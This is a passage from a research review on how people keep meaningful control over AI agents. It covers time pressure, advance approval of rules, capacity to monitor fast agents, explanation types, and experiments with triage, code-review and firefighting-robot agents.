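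Shaikh and Cruz (2022), in *AI in human teams*, gave some of 56 teams an intelligent assistant and put some of them under time pressure while they worked on a creative task. Teams short of time used the assistant more often and did worse on the task than teams with enough time. Members of teams with an assistant interacted less with one another, whether or not they were short of time. The same caution applies to these findings, which describe what teams did and don't show whether members trusted the assistant or felt in control of the work. Asking the assistant may simply have been quicker than asking a colleague.

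Of these deadline experiments, only the Pac-Man study reports trust ratings. At the end, 10 of the 15 students who started without a time limit said they trusted the agent, as did 11 of the 15 who started under time pressure. Shajari and colleagues conclude that urgency does not affect trust, but their data don't support this. Both groups had completed both rounds before giving this rating, so the comparison shows only that the order of the rounds made little difference. To measure urgency's effect, the researchers would have needed to ask about trust after each round.

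Time pressure can also make people rely less on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people answered a question and then saw an AI's recommendation. When people had less time to look at the problem before their first answer, they did not consistently rely more on the AI. When they had less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation, they usually relied on it less.

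Both results could arise because haste pushes people towards whichever answer takes less effort. Accepting the recommendation is quickest for people who see it before they have an answer, while those who already have an answer finish soonest by keeping it. The small rise in Swaroop and colleagues' group that answered first doesn't quite fit this explanation, although people in that group could ignore the clock and take longer to reconsider. Pressure may also affect different people and tasks differently. Haduong (2025), in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, put people under performance and time pressure and found that pressure could both improve and worsen how they took an AI's advice.

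Relying more on an aid can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier finding by Rice and Keller (2009) that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it more and did as well as the aid or better. The hurried operators did better because they interfered less with a reliable aid, which is not evidence that they had more control.

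Designers also can't infer how much control people feel from how often they follow an agent. Two doctors might each accept 19 out of 20 recommendations during a busy shift. One might glance at each patient, agree with the agent and feel that she is running the unit with its help, while the other has stopped looking and feels that the agent is running the unit. Their acceptance rates would be the same, so a designer would have to ask them how much control they felt.

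### Control exercised in advance

Longer deadlines don't help when an agent has to act faster than any human could. For example, the operator of a ship's missile-defence system reviews its firing rules on Monday, which require an object to approach above a certain speed, be on course to hit the ship and send no friendly signal. She tests the rules on recorded approaches, finds them right and approves them. On Tuesday, a missile appears and the system shoots it down in under a second, so she learns about it only when she hears the noise.

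The operator had no deadline on Tuesday because nobody asked her anything, and on a quiet shift she may not have felt any urgency. The only problem is the agent's speed. If the TNO conditions apply to the shot itself, she had no time to evaluate it and no chance to monitor it, so she should feel little control.

One could reply that the operator exercised her control on Monday, when she had a whole day to evaluate the rules, and she understood and endorsed them. The system then did what she had told it to. Between attacks she can watch how it behaves, change the rules or switch it off. All five TNO conditions can hold if they are applied to the rules instead of the shot. Making the system wait for her approval would also give her less control over what she cares about most, because the missile would hit the ship.

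This reply is good, but it covers only the situations she thought of. Suppose that on Wednesday a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transmitter dives towards the ship. It meets every condition in the rules, so the system fires, although the operator would never have ordered that shot. She controlled the rules but had not foreseen this aircraft. The value of advance control therefore depends on how well she can foresee what the system will encounter. She may foresee nearly everything that matters in open ocean with no other traffic, but she can't near a busy airport. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) similarly treats meaningful human control as varying with the context and with the competence of the available people and machines.

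People may not feel advance control even when they have it. None of the health professionals interviewed by van der Waa and colleagues felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control over the autonomous agent. Similarly, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they give to a computer. A day's delay between command and outcome seems unlikely to help.

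Neither result shows how much control the missile operator would feel she had. She might lack the instinctive feeling of having caused something and still judge, when asked later, that she was in charge. The health professionals had also prepared much less than she has. They answered general questions, such as whether age should count, without first seeing which patients would lose a bed as a result. An operator who has watched her rules handle a hundred recorded approaches has a far better idea of what she is approving. That might make her feel more in control, but it might also show her how many approaches she could never have judged herself.

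People may not need to feel in control of fast actions that hardly depend on their values. The right moment to inflate a car's airbag, for example, hardly depends on the driver's values, and drivers don't usually complain that it inflates without their input within a fraction of a second of a crash. The decision to fire at an aircraft that may carry people is different because it clearly involves the operator's values.

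A framework published in 2026 by researchers at TNO develops the idea of preparing in advance. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, argue that meaningful human control depends on when decisions happen and how long people have to judge them, as well as on who decides. They drew six guidelines from existing research and two workshops with experts:

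- Anticipation: the team forecasts what is coming, so that it can prepare before the pressure rises.
- Adaptive task allocation: the division of work between humans and agents changes with urgency and workload.
- Prepared routines: the team rehearses responses in advance, including "plays", which are set patterns of coordinated action like those in a sports playbook.
- Adaptable information and action: the agent limits how much it tells people when they are busy, and work agreements made beforehand regulate what it reports and how independently it acts.
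- Trust calibration: explanations and prompts to question the agent help people trust it neither too much nor too little.
- Continuous monitoring: the team keeps track of its performance, its collaboration and the condition of its members, and adjusts its plans.

Under the framework, planners should also decide in advance when a human should supervise, intervene or take over, particularly when a decision is ethically sensitive or has a large impact. Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, makes a similar point about AI agents in general, that people should not have to stop at every small step but must be able to stop when a decision requires it. In the emergency doctor's case, the agent could place straightforward patients on its own and pause whenever two patients have equal claims to the last bed. The pause would give her time to evaluate the decisions she most wants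 to make herself, if the agent recognises such cases.

The guidelines are harder to apply to the missile-defence system. Neerincx and colleagues describe adaptive task allocation, in which humans attend to time-critical work at once while agents handle routine work. On the ship, a human can't do the time-critical work. The operator has to intervene before an attack or between attacks, for example when an airliner's route brings it close to the ship and she can narrow the rules or suspend them. Prepared routines could help her make that change quickly. But they did not test the guidelines in an experiment, so we don't know whether an operator who had prepared this way would feel that Tuesday's shot was hers.

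## Being able to monitor the agent

Between attacks, the missile operator could still watch how the system behaved and narrow its rules. Someone who wants to control an agent by monitoring it in this way needs four things:

1. Visibility: the person can see what the agent does, early enough for it to matter.
2. Time: the person can look at the agent's actions and still do their other work.
3. Skill: the person can tell a good decision from a bad one.
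4. Power to intervene: the person can stop, change or reverse what they object to.

Monitoring the agent takes both time and the skill to judge its placements. A hospital manager with no medical training might see every placement and have all day to study them, but still be unable to judge them. An experienced doctor with forty patients of her own could judge the placements but doesn't have time to.

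The TNO condition on monitoring includes time and skill, and it assumes that the person can see what the agent is doing. It doesn't include the power to intervene, which monitoring doesn't strictly require, because a person can notice a problem without being able to do anything about it.

### A perfect display with no stop button

Suppose the emergency doctor's display shows each placement the moment the agent makes it. The agent works slowly enough for her to study every placement, and she has twenty years of experience in triage. But she knows she can't stop the agent or reverse a placement.

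For the first hour, the doctor watching the display agrees with all the agent's decisions and feels fairly comfortable. Then the agent sends home a woman whose breathing is getting worse. The doctor notices within seconds but can't stop it. A colleague without the display would have been just as unable to stop it, but he wouldn't have known about it. After a serious disagreement like this, the display may well make the doctor feel less in control than she would have without it.

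She might run to the door and call the woman back, which would be a way to intervene even though it isn't part of the agent's software. But if she is watching from another city and nobody answers the phone, she can see what is happening on the display but can't intervene. The health professionals who supervised TNO's autonomous agent were in a similar position, except that the agent also worked too fast for them to follow.

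Adding a stop button doesn't always solve the problem. If the only button halts all placements, the doctor may hesitate to press it over one mistake and leave a dozen patients waiting. A button that reverses a single placement is more useful, but only while the patient is still in the building. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. If so, designers can give even a very capable agent a stop button, and they are responsible if they don't.

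### When the agent decides faster than a person can check

An agent might sort messages to a national health line into urgent and routine, one every 5 seconds. If the nurse who supervises it needs 20 seconds to read a message and judge whether the agent sorted it correctly, she can check at most one message in four.

If she checks all of them in order, she falls further behind. After an hour she will be reading a message that the agent sorted 45 minutes earlier. To keep up, she has to skip three messages out of four. If the agent wrongly marks 20 urgent messages an hour as routine and she checks a random quarter of all messages, she will find about five of these errors an hour.

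Now let the agent flag the messages it is least certain about, 72 an hour. Checking them takes the nurse 24 minutes, so she can easily keep up. How many errors she finds depends on the quality of the flags. With good flags, 16 of the 20 errors might be among the flagged messages. With poor flags, it might be only 4, because the agent's certainty is usually high even when it makes a mistake. She could also spend the remaining 36 minutes checking 108 of the 648 messages without a flag:

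| What the nurse checks | Checks per hour | Errors found with good flags | Errors found with poor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of all messages | 180 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagged messages only | 72 | 16 | 4 |
| Flagged messages and random others | 180 | About 17 | About 7 |

(This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at.)

With poor flags, checking only the flagged messages is worse than checking at random. The nurse wouldn't notice, because she would clear every flag with time to spare whether the flags were good or poor. She might feel equally in control either way, although she would miss 4 errors an hour with good flags and 16 with poor ones. The random checks find few additional errors, but without them she can't tell how many errors the flags miss.

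A supervisor can have enough time on average and still have none when the agent makes a serious mistake. If ten flags arrive at once, she needs 200 seconds to clear them. If she spends ten minutes on a difficult phone call, the agent sorts 120 messages while nobody watches. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on operators of several drones, which found that people may neglect to monitor agents when other work peaks. It also describes a simulated mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The workload exceeded acceptable limits for most of the mission, particularly when the operator had to communicate.

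Some software companies now face a similar shortage of human attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level.

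The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review bots took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Like the nurse, the reviewers seem to have had limited capacity for detailed review, and most of the extra work went through with a lighter human check or none.

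A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing to criticise. The study also found no sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, although this measure misses many kinds of defect. Because the study used activity records, it measured how much people reviewed but not whether they still felt in control of the code.

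### Seeing the agent's reasons and certainty

Flags help a supervisor decide where to look. An agent can also display its reasons for every decision and how certain it is, which researchers call transparency. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of transparency on 38 students in 19 groups, each made up of two students and one agent. In each of eight rounds, a group had six minutes to study past crime data and place police resources on a map of Denver. The group earned money for the crimes these resources would have prevented. The agent followed a script and placed 12 resources per round, and either student could move them.

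In the high-transparency rounds, the agent gave a reason for each placement, and people could look up whether its certainty was high or medium. In the low-transparency rounds, it gave no reason and listed its certainty as unknown. With the agent's reliability and the round number held constant, people's trust ratings were an estimated 0.30 points lower in the low-transparency rounds (B = −0.30, p < 0.001). Making the agent less reliable lowered trust by almost the same amount, 0.31 points.

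Low transparency also reduced trust in the human teammate, by 0.13 points (p = 0.012), and people thought their team worked together less well. The researchers conclude that the missing communication disrupted people's relations with each other as well as with the agent. Perhaps the two people had less to discuss when neither knew why the agent had chosen a location.

However, low transparency didn't significantly change how people behaved. They moved about a third of a placement more per round (p = 0.09), and they didn't find the task significantly more demanding.

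In both kinds of round, a sound announced each placement and everyone could see it on the map. The experiment therefore varied what people knew about the agent's decisions, not whether they could see them. It also measured people's trust, not their sense of control. A person might trust an agent less without knowing its reasons and still feel in control, because they can see every placement and move the ones they dislike.

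### When supervising replaces doing

A doctor who sorts patients herself knows what is happening because she is doing it. Once an agent sorts them, she has to find out by watching. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how such a change affects the sense of agency. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, supervised an aircraft in a simulator. Whenever another aircraft blocked its path, it had to change direction. The software always detected the obstacle, but the division of the remaining work varied:

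| Level of automation | Chooses the new direction | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | Computer | Person | Person |
| High | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. They did nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order, and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

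The time estimates measured the sense of agency indirectly, through intentional binding. This is the tendency to perceive the delay between one's own action and its effect as shorter. For example, if a message appears 1.5 seconds after people press the button, someone who estimates the delay at 1.2 seconds shows more binding than someone who estimates it at 1.6 seconds.

With each increase in automation, participants felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre and judged the delay to be longer, and both trends were significant (p < 0.01). At the three levels where participants pressed the button themselves, their final action was the same, but they felt less like the cause when the computer had chosen the direction, and less still when it had also entered it. A supervisor who only approves an agent's finished decisions might feel a similar loss of control.

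At full automation, participants had the same display as before but could only watch. They gave their lowest ratings here, which was accurate because they had not caused anything. But these ratings don't show whether they felt the flight was out of control. A supervisor with a working veto might feel in control of the aircraft without feeling that she caused a manoeuvre, but the experiment had no condition with a veto.

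Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. Berberian and colleagues argue that it does, because each participant's time estimates rose as their ratings of causation fell, with an average correlation of −0.84. But they calculated each correlation from only four levels of automation. Any two measures that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly, even if they change for different reasons.

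Kong raises the possibility that binding reflects only causality or predictability. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the flight experiment partly this way, as evidence that automation weakened people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. But at three of the levels, the same button press carried out the manoeuvre, with the same possible delays. If binding depended only on whether one event causes another, it should have been equally strong at all three. That it differed supports the agency interpretation, although the difference could also have come from attention, if people who had just chosen and entered a direction paid less attention to the time.

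Two other features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret. At full automation people didn't press a button, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound instead, and this change could have affected their estimates. When the delay was only 0.75 seconds, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that binding occurs only within a range of delays that depends on the task. They can't check whether automation also left the feeling of causation unchanged at short delays, because each rating covered all three delays together. The ratings are imperfect evidence of felt control too, because they concern causing the manoeuvre rather than directing the flight.

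Supervising can also make it harder to take over. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which automation leaves operators with little to do and unable to assess the situation and regain control when it fails. Some researchers propose a weaker sense of agency as one cause. Lack of practice is another plausible one, and the two probably occur together. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* points out that the question is especially important when the supervisor has to answer for the system's failures.

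*Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people could stop an action that had become inappropriate. In the experiment, which imitated some aspects of partially automated driving, people shared control with an AI that often, but not always, stopped the action for them. They became significantly slower to stop it themselves, even when the AI did not intervene. The study tested a reaction that takes a fraction of a second, so the result may not apply to a nurse who has 20 seconds to think.

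### How people supervise current agents

Recent studies of AI agents show how people monitor an agent when they can see and change its steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people completed six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on a language model. The tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

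The agent's plan for the currency task combined two transactions in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent failed every time for people who could not edit the plan, but only 11% to 20% of them said they did not trust the plan. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got a correct result. Editing damaged some plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

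People did better when the mistake was easier to recognise. In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent followed its own plan, people who could correct its actions succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could not.

The participants who could edit and correct were able to see what the agent was doing and step in, but many probably lacked the skill to do it well. To spot the flaw in the currency plan, they had to know how this agent turned steps into actions, which they had only just learned in a short tutorial. Being involved didn't significantly change how much people trusted the agent, and it didn't make them better at judging when to trust it. The researchers also measured workload and confidence, but not how much control people felt they had. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so current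 agents may make fewer such mistakes, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that skill matters. Anthropic, an AI company, used its own model to classify about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%.

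Anthropic's model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A user who failed to spot the agent's mistakes was therefore more likely to count as a novice, so some of the link between expertise and success comes from how Anthropic measured expertise. Skilled users also had more to monitor, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for novices.

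To see how supervision changes with experience, Anthropic analysed how often users approve and interrupt the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

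Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving actions one by one to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove that experienced users monitor more. New users can reject an action when the agent asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. Users provided missing technical information or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, but they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

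The agent also stops to ask questions, which resembles flagging. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments, in which case its users have the same problem as the nurse with poor flags.

These usage data, like the acceptance rates of the two busy doctors, don't show how much control people felt they had.

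### The burden of watching everything

Having to monitor everything can make people feel less in control, even if monitoring otherwise makes them feel more in control. A nurse who is responsible for 720 messages an hour but can read only 180, for example, knows that she is missing most of them. Most of the professionals in the TNO interviews struggled to follow the agent's patients as well as their own. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that people who edited plans and corrected actions reported a higher workload, and concluded that involvement made users less confident in their decisions.

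However, the TNO claim is about having enough time and skill to monitor, not about having to monitor everything. The head of a hospital pharmacy doesn't check every prescription her staff prepare, but she can still feel in charge because she can look at any of them, judge it and have it changed. Likewise, the nurse might feel more in control if she only had to answer for flagged messages and could open any other message when she wanted to. Anthropic similarly argues that people overseeing AI don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

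This answers the objection, but it also means a person can feel in control because of checks she could make but never does. The head of the pharmacy has good reason to feel in charge if she sometimes checks a prescription and finds that her staff filled it correctly. If she hasn't checked one for a year, her feeling depends on trusting them, and she may have lost some of the skill needed to find a mistake.

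An experiment could give two groups the same agent, display and stop button, but require one group to check every decision and let the other choose which to check. The researchers would plant errors among the agent's decisions, count how many each group caught, and ask people how much they felt they had directed the result. If having to check everything reduces people's sense of control, the group that could choose should report feeling more in control. That group might also catch fewer errors, in which case they would feel more in control while using that control less.

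## Understanding the agent's advice

A nurse who opens one of the agent's decisions still has to understand it. She may know what the agent will do, why it will do it, or what would happen under each of her options, and she can know one of these without the others.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe how the agent in the TNO triage studies placed patients. It gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each characteristic that its human teammate had said should count. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care and those with at least 1.5 for the ward. Suppose the teammate, an emergency doctor, gave priority to parents and to patients under 60. A 45-year-old father with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and qualifies for intensive care. A childless man of the same age with the same symptoms scores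 2 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 2 and goes to the ward.

A doctor who has watched the agent for an hour may correctly predict where the father will go without knowing about the points. If she knows the points, she can also give the reason. But she still doesn't know whether the childless man is likely to survive on the ward, because in the simulation that also depended on his general fitness, which the agent's rule ignored. To judge the agent's decisions, she needs some idea of their consequences as well as the rule.

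### Types of explanation

Suppose the agent recommends the ward for a woman with average symptoms. It could explain this in at least four ways:

- Confidence: how sure the agent is. "This recommendation was right for 17 of the last 20 similar patients."
- Feature contributions: which facts about the case affected the result, and how much. "Her symptoms added 2 points, and her age took off 0.25."
- Contrastive: why the agent chose this option over another. "The ward rather than intensive care, because her symptoms are average and not severe."
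- Potential consequences: what may happen under each option. "On the ward she may get worse overnight. In intensive care she would be safer, but she would take the last bed."

Each type leaves something out. A confidence figure helps the doctor decide whether to rely on the advice but gives her no reason for it. Feature contributions are quick to read in a chart and can expose a bias, such as favouring married patients when the guidelines forbid it. However, van der Waa and colleagues warn that feature contributions can mislead people and don't explain why a feature matters. A contrastive explanation gives a reason, but the agent has to infer which alternative the doctor has in mind, which is easy only when there are few options. Potential consequences show her what is at stake but not how the agent works.

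An agent can also display information without explaining it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) limits "transparency" to disclosing information and calls clarifying it "explainability". By these definitions, a screen that shows the father's score of 2.5 is transparent, but the doctor needs an explanation to learn where the number came from.

### An agent that chooses who decides

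Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, compared feature contributions with potential consequences in a simulated fire. They asked 72 people, nearly all under 35, to search a burning building of 14 offices with a robot. They modelled the task on how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its firefighting robot. Each participant did two searches of up to 15 minutes, each with a different robot.

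Participants faced four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate the victims first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured. The robot proposed whether it or the participant should decide, but did not recommend an answer. It based its proposal on a prediction of how morally sensitive people would find the situation, on a scale from 0 to 6.

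To build these predictions, the researchers asked firefighters which facts matter most and had 54 people rate described situations. They then fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. This is the formula for sending someone in to rescue a victim:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the source, the prediction is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

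The less autonomous robot left a decision to the participant when the prediction exceeded 3.5, and the more autonomous one did so only above 5.0. At a prediction of 4.47, the less autonomous robot would hand over the decision, while the more autonomous one would decide alone. With 20 minutes left, the prediction rises to 5.47 and both robots would hand over the decision. The researchers set the thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point where the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable, on average, with a robot deciding. Participants could always overrule the robot's proposal and either take the decision themselves or give it to the robot.

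Both robots always displayed the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group of participants saw only this. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. A third saw possible good and bad consequences that the researchers had written beforehand for both options. In the simulation, for example, putting out a fire first could make iron fall and block the exit, while evacuating first could let the fire spread.

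These explanations differ in subject as well as type. The chart explains why the robot would make the decision or hand it over, whereas the consequences concern the decision itself. If the two groups behave differently, either difference could be the cause.

### What changed with autonomy and explanations

The less autonomous robot did better on several measures:

| Measure | Less autonomous | More autonomous | Difference significant? |
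|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions left to the participant | 70.62% | 18.58% | Not tested |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | No (p = 0.34) |
| Meaningful human control (0 to 100%) | 50.58% | 46.90% | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Moral trust here means participants' ratings of how ethical and sincere the robot was. Participants also agreed more with the less autonomous robot, reporting higher agreement in a questionnaire and overruling its proposals less often.

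Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one robot left them almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. That fits the results on agreement, but fewer than a third of all participants stated that preference.

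Each explanation covered a single decision, so a participant could understand every proposal and still not notice how often the robot decided for itself. Someone who doesn't notice that the robot is making four out of five decisions may also overestimate how much she is directing the rescue. The researchers suggest that future robots also explain their overall behaviour.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust, reported agreement or the control score (p = 0.17 for control). But people who saw the potential consequences overruled the robots more often than either of the other groups, mostly by taking decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often as the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1. The other groups showed no such trend.

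Explanation type had a small effect on overruling (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). Across all three groups, participants took back only about 27% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous robot had kept, although by the researchers' standard a human should have made all of them.

### A control score that equals its lowest part

The researchers calculated the score for meaningful human control from five components, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

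1. Exercise of control: ratings of seven statements adapted from the TNO questionnaire, on matters such as overview, time pressure and discomfort.
2. Involvement: the share of correct answers to questions about the fire and the victims, which the researchers asked while the task was paused.
3. Understanding of the agent: the share of correct answers to questions about the robot.
4. Interaction: how often the participant overruled the robot, or let it be, when the researchers thought they should.
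5. Understanding of responsibility: ratings of how morally responsible participants held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes.

The control score is the lowest of five component scores. If a participant scores 0.50 for understanding the agent, 0.65 for responsibility, 0.80 for interaction, and 0.70 and 0.75 for the other two, her average is 0.68 but her control score is 0.50. A better explanation that raised her understanding score would also raise her control score, but only up to 0.65, where responsibility would become the lowest. An explanation that raised only her interaction score would leave her control score at 0.50. This may be one reason why explaining consequences changed what people did without significantly changing their control scores.

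Under the rule, strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. That is partly reasonable, since someone who understands a robot perfectly but never intervenes when she should isn't controlling it well. But the rule also depends on 0.5 meaning the same thing on every component. For understanding, participants chose among four answers, so someone who guessed would get about 0.25. Some of the questions tested memory, such as which office the robot had found an injured man in, and a participant could forget that and still know exactly when the robot would hand over a decision.

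Understanding of the agent was most often the lowest component (39.46% of cases), followed by involvement and exercise of control (19.05% each), responsibility (12.24%) and interaction (10.20%). Participants may have understood the robots poorly, or the questions about the robots may have been the hardest.

The interaction component also favoured the less autonomous robot. With that robot, the researchers counted only unnecessary changes as errors, so a participant who never overruled anything would get full marks. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant would make an error every time the robot kept a decision between 4.2 and 5.0. Interaction was the lowest component in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1.37% with the other. One could defend this scoring because a robot that hands over the right decisions leaves people less to correct, but then part of the gap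 of less than four points in the control score reflects how well the robot divided the work rather than how well people controlled it.

The rule comes from research on automated driving. Before the experiment in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) discussed the rule with five experts on meaningful human control. One objected that a single final score removes information, and the others agreed.

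In the researchers' own example, the final score doesn't show how many weaknesses an operator has. The example uses an earlier, four-step version of the rule, in which each number is the lowest score so far. An overloaded operator gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's final score is lower, but only because of trouble interacting with the robot. The inexperienced operator is weak in interaction and in understanding both the robot and their responsibility for it. The overloaded operator may therefore be easier to help, despite the lower score.

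### When understanding leads to disagreement

Suppose the more autonomous robot proposes to decide for itself whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured woman. The participant sees a predicted sensitivity of 4.5 and lets the robot decide. In another run, the participant also reads that the building may collapse on the firefighters and that the woman may die if nobody goes in. The participant now understands the stakes better, no longer endorses the robot's proposal, and makes the decision herself.

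So understanding and endorsement, which the TNO claim lists together, need not increase together. People sometimes accept a suggestion because they don't know enough to object to it, and a good explanation can lead them to reject it. An explanation can also persuade someone who had doubted good advice to accept it. The outcome depends on how good the advice is and what the person cares about.

The firefighting experiment fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The participants who read about consequences overruled the robots more but didn't report significantly less agreement in the questionnaire. Verhagen and colleagues also don't compare how well the three groups understood the robots, so we can only infer from what this group read and did that it understood more.

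Interviews with 22 of the participants give some idea of their motives. Those who had read about consequences and taken decisions back from the robot mostly mentioned the robot's ability, how well it matched their own views, or human control and responsibility. One said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". This person objected to the robot deciding at all, but might have made the same choice as the robot.

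Taking a decision back could strengthen felt control, because the person is directing the team, but it also gives them more to do. In the group that read about consequences, the ratings of overview, time pressure and discomfort were the lowest component in 24% of cases, compared with about 16% to 17% in the other groups. The researchers attributed this to the extra mental effort of making more decisions. Neither these ratings nor the TNO scale measures felt control itself, so the experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

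### Explaining effects that come later

A person who instructs an agent in advance has to wait to see the results, and the health professionals in the TNO interviews felt less control when the consequences came late. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested whether explanations could restore that sense of control.

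In the experiment, 34 people each led a simulated rescue team after a disaster. They first ranked victims' characteristics, such as age, gender and vital signs, by priority. A robot then rescued victims according to that ranking over three rounds, while the leader could only watch. Half of the participants also saw a two-part explanation. The first part identified the next victim the robot would rescue and the priority that had decided it. The second part, a counterfactual, described what the robot would have done under a different ranking. In one example from the thesis, the robot would have rescued B instead of A if the leader had ranked youth above gender.

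Zhang calls the first part "consequential", but it describes how the leader's ranking affects the robot's choice, not what would happen to the victims. The thesis therefore tested whether it helps to know what the agent will do and why. A firefighter Zhang consulted beforehand had ranked this combination first for the sense of control it gave him.

The explanations helped people follow the task. Participants who saw them correctly answered 40% of the questions about what would happen next, compared with 26% for those who didn't (p = 0.036). But the two groups rated their sense of control almost the same, averaging 3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without (p = 0.869).

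Across all participants, those who predicted events better also felt more in control (a correlation of 0.42). This can be consistent with the first result, because the expected effect of the explanations on felt control is small. In Zhang's statistical model, each additional 10 percentage points on the prediction questions was associated with 0.17 points more felt control. The explanations raised prediction scores by about 14 percentage points, so the expected rise in felt control is only about 0.23 points. With 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. Given the spread of the ratings, the true difference could be roughly 0.4 points in either direction, so the result doesn't show that explanations have no effect.

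Gaming experience could also explain the correlation. People who often played computer games felt more in control than those who rarely did (3.44 versus 2.96), and Zhang suggests that frequent players may process information better under pressure.

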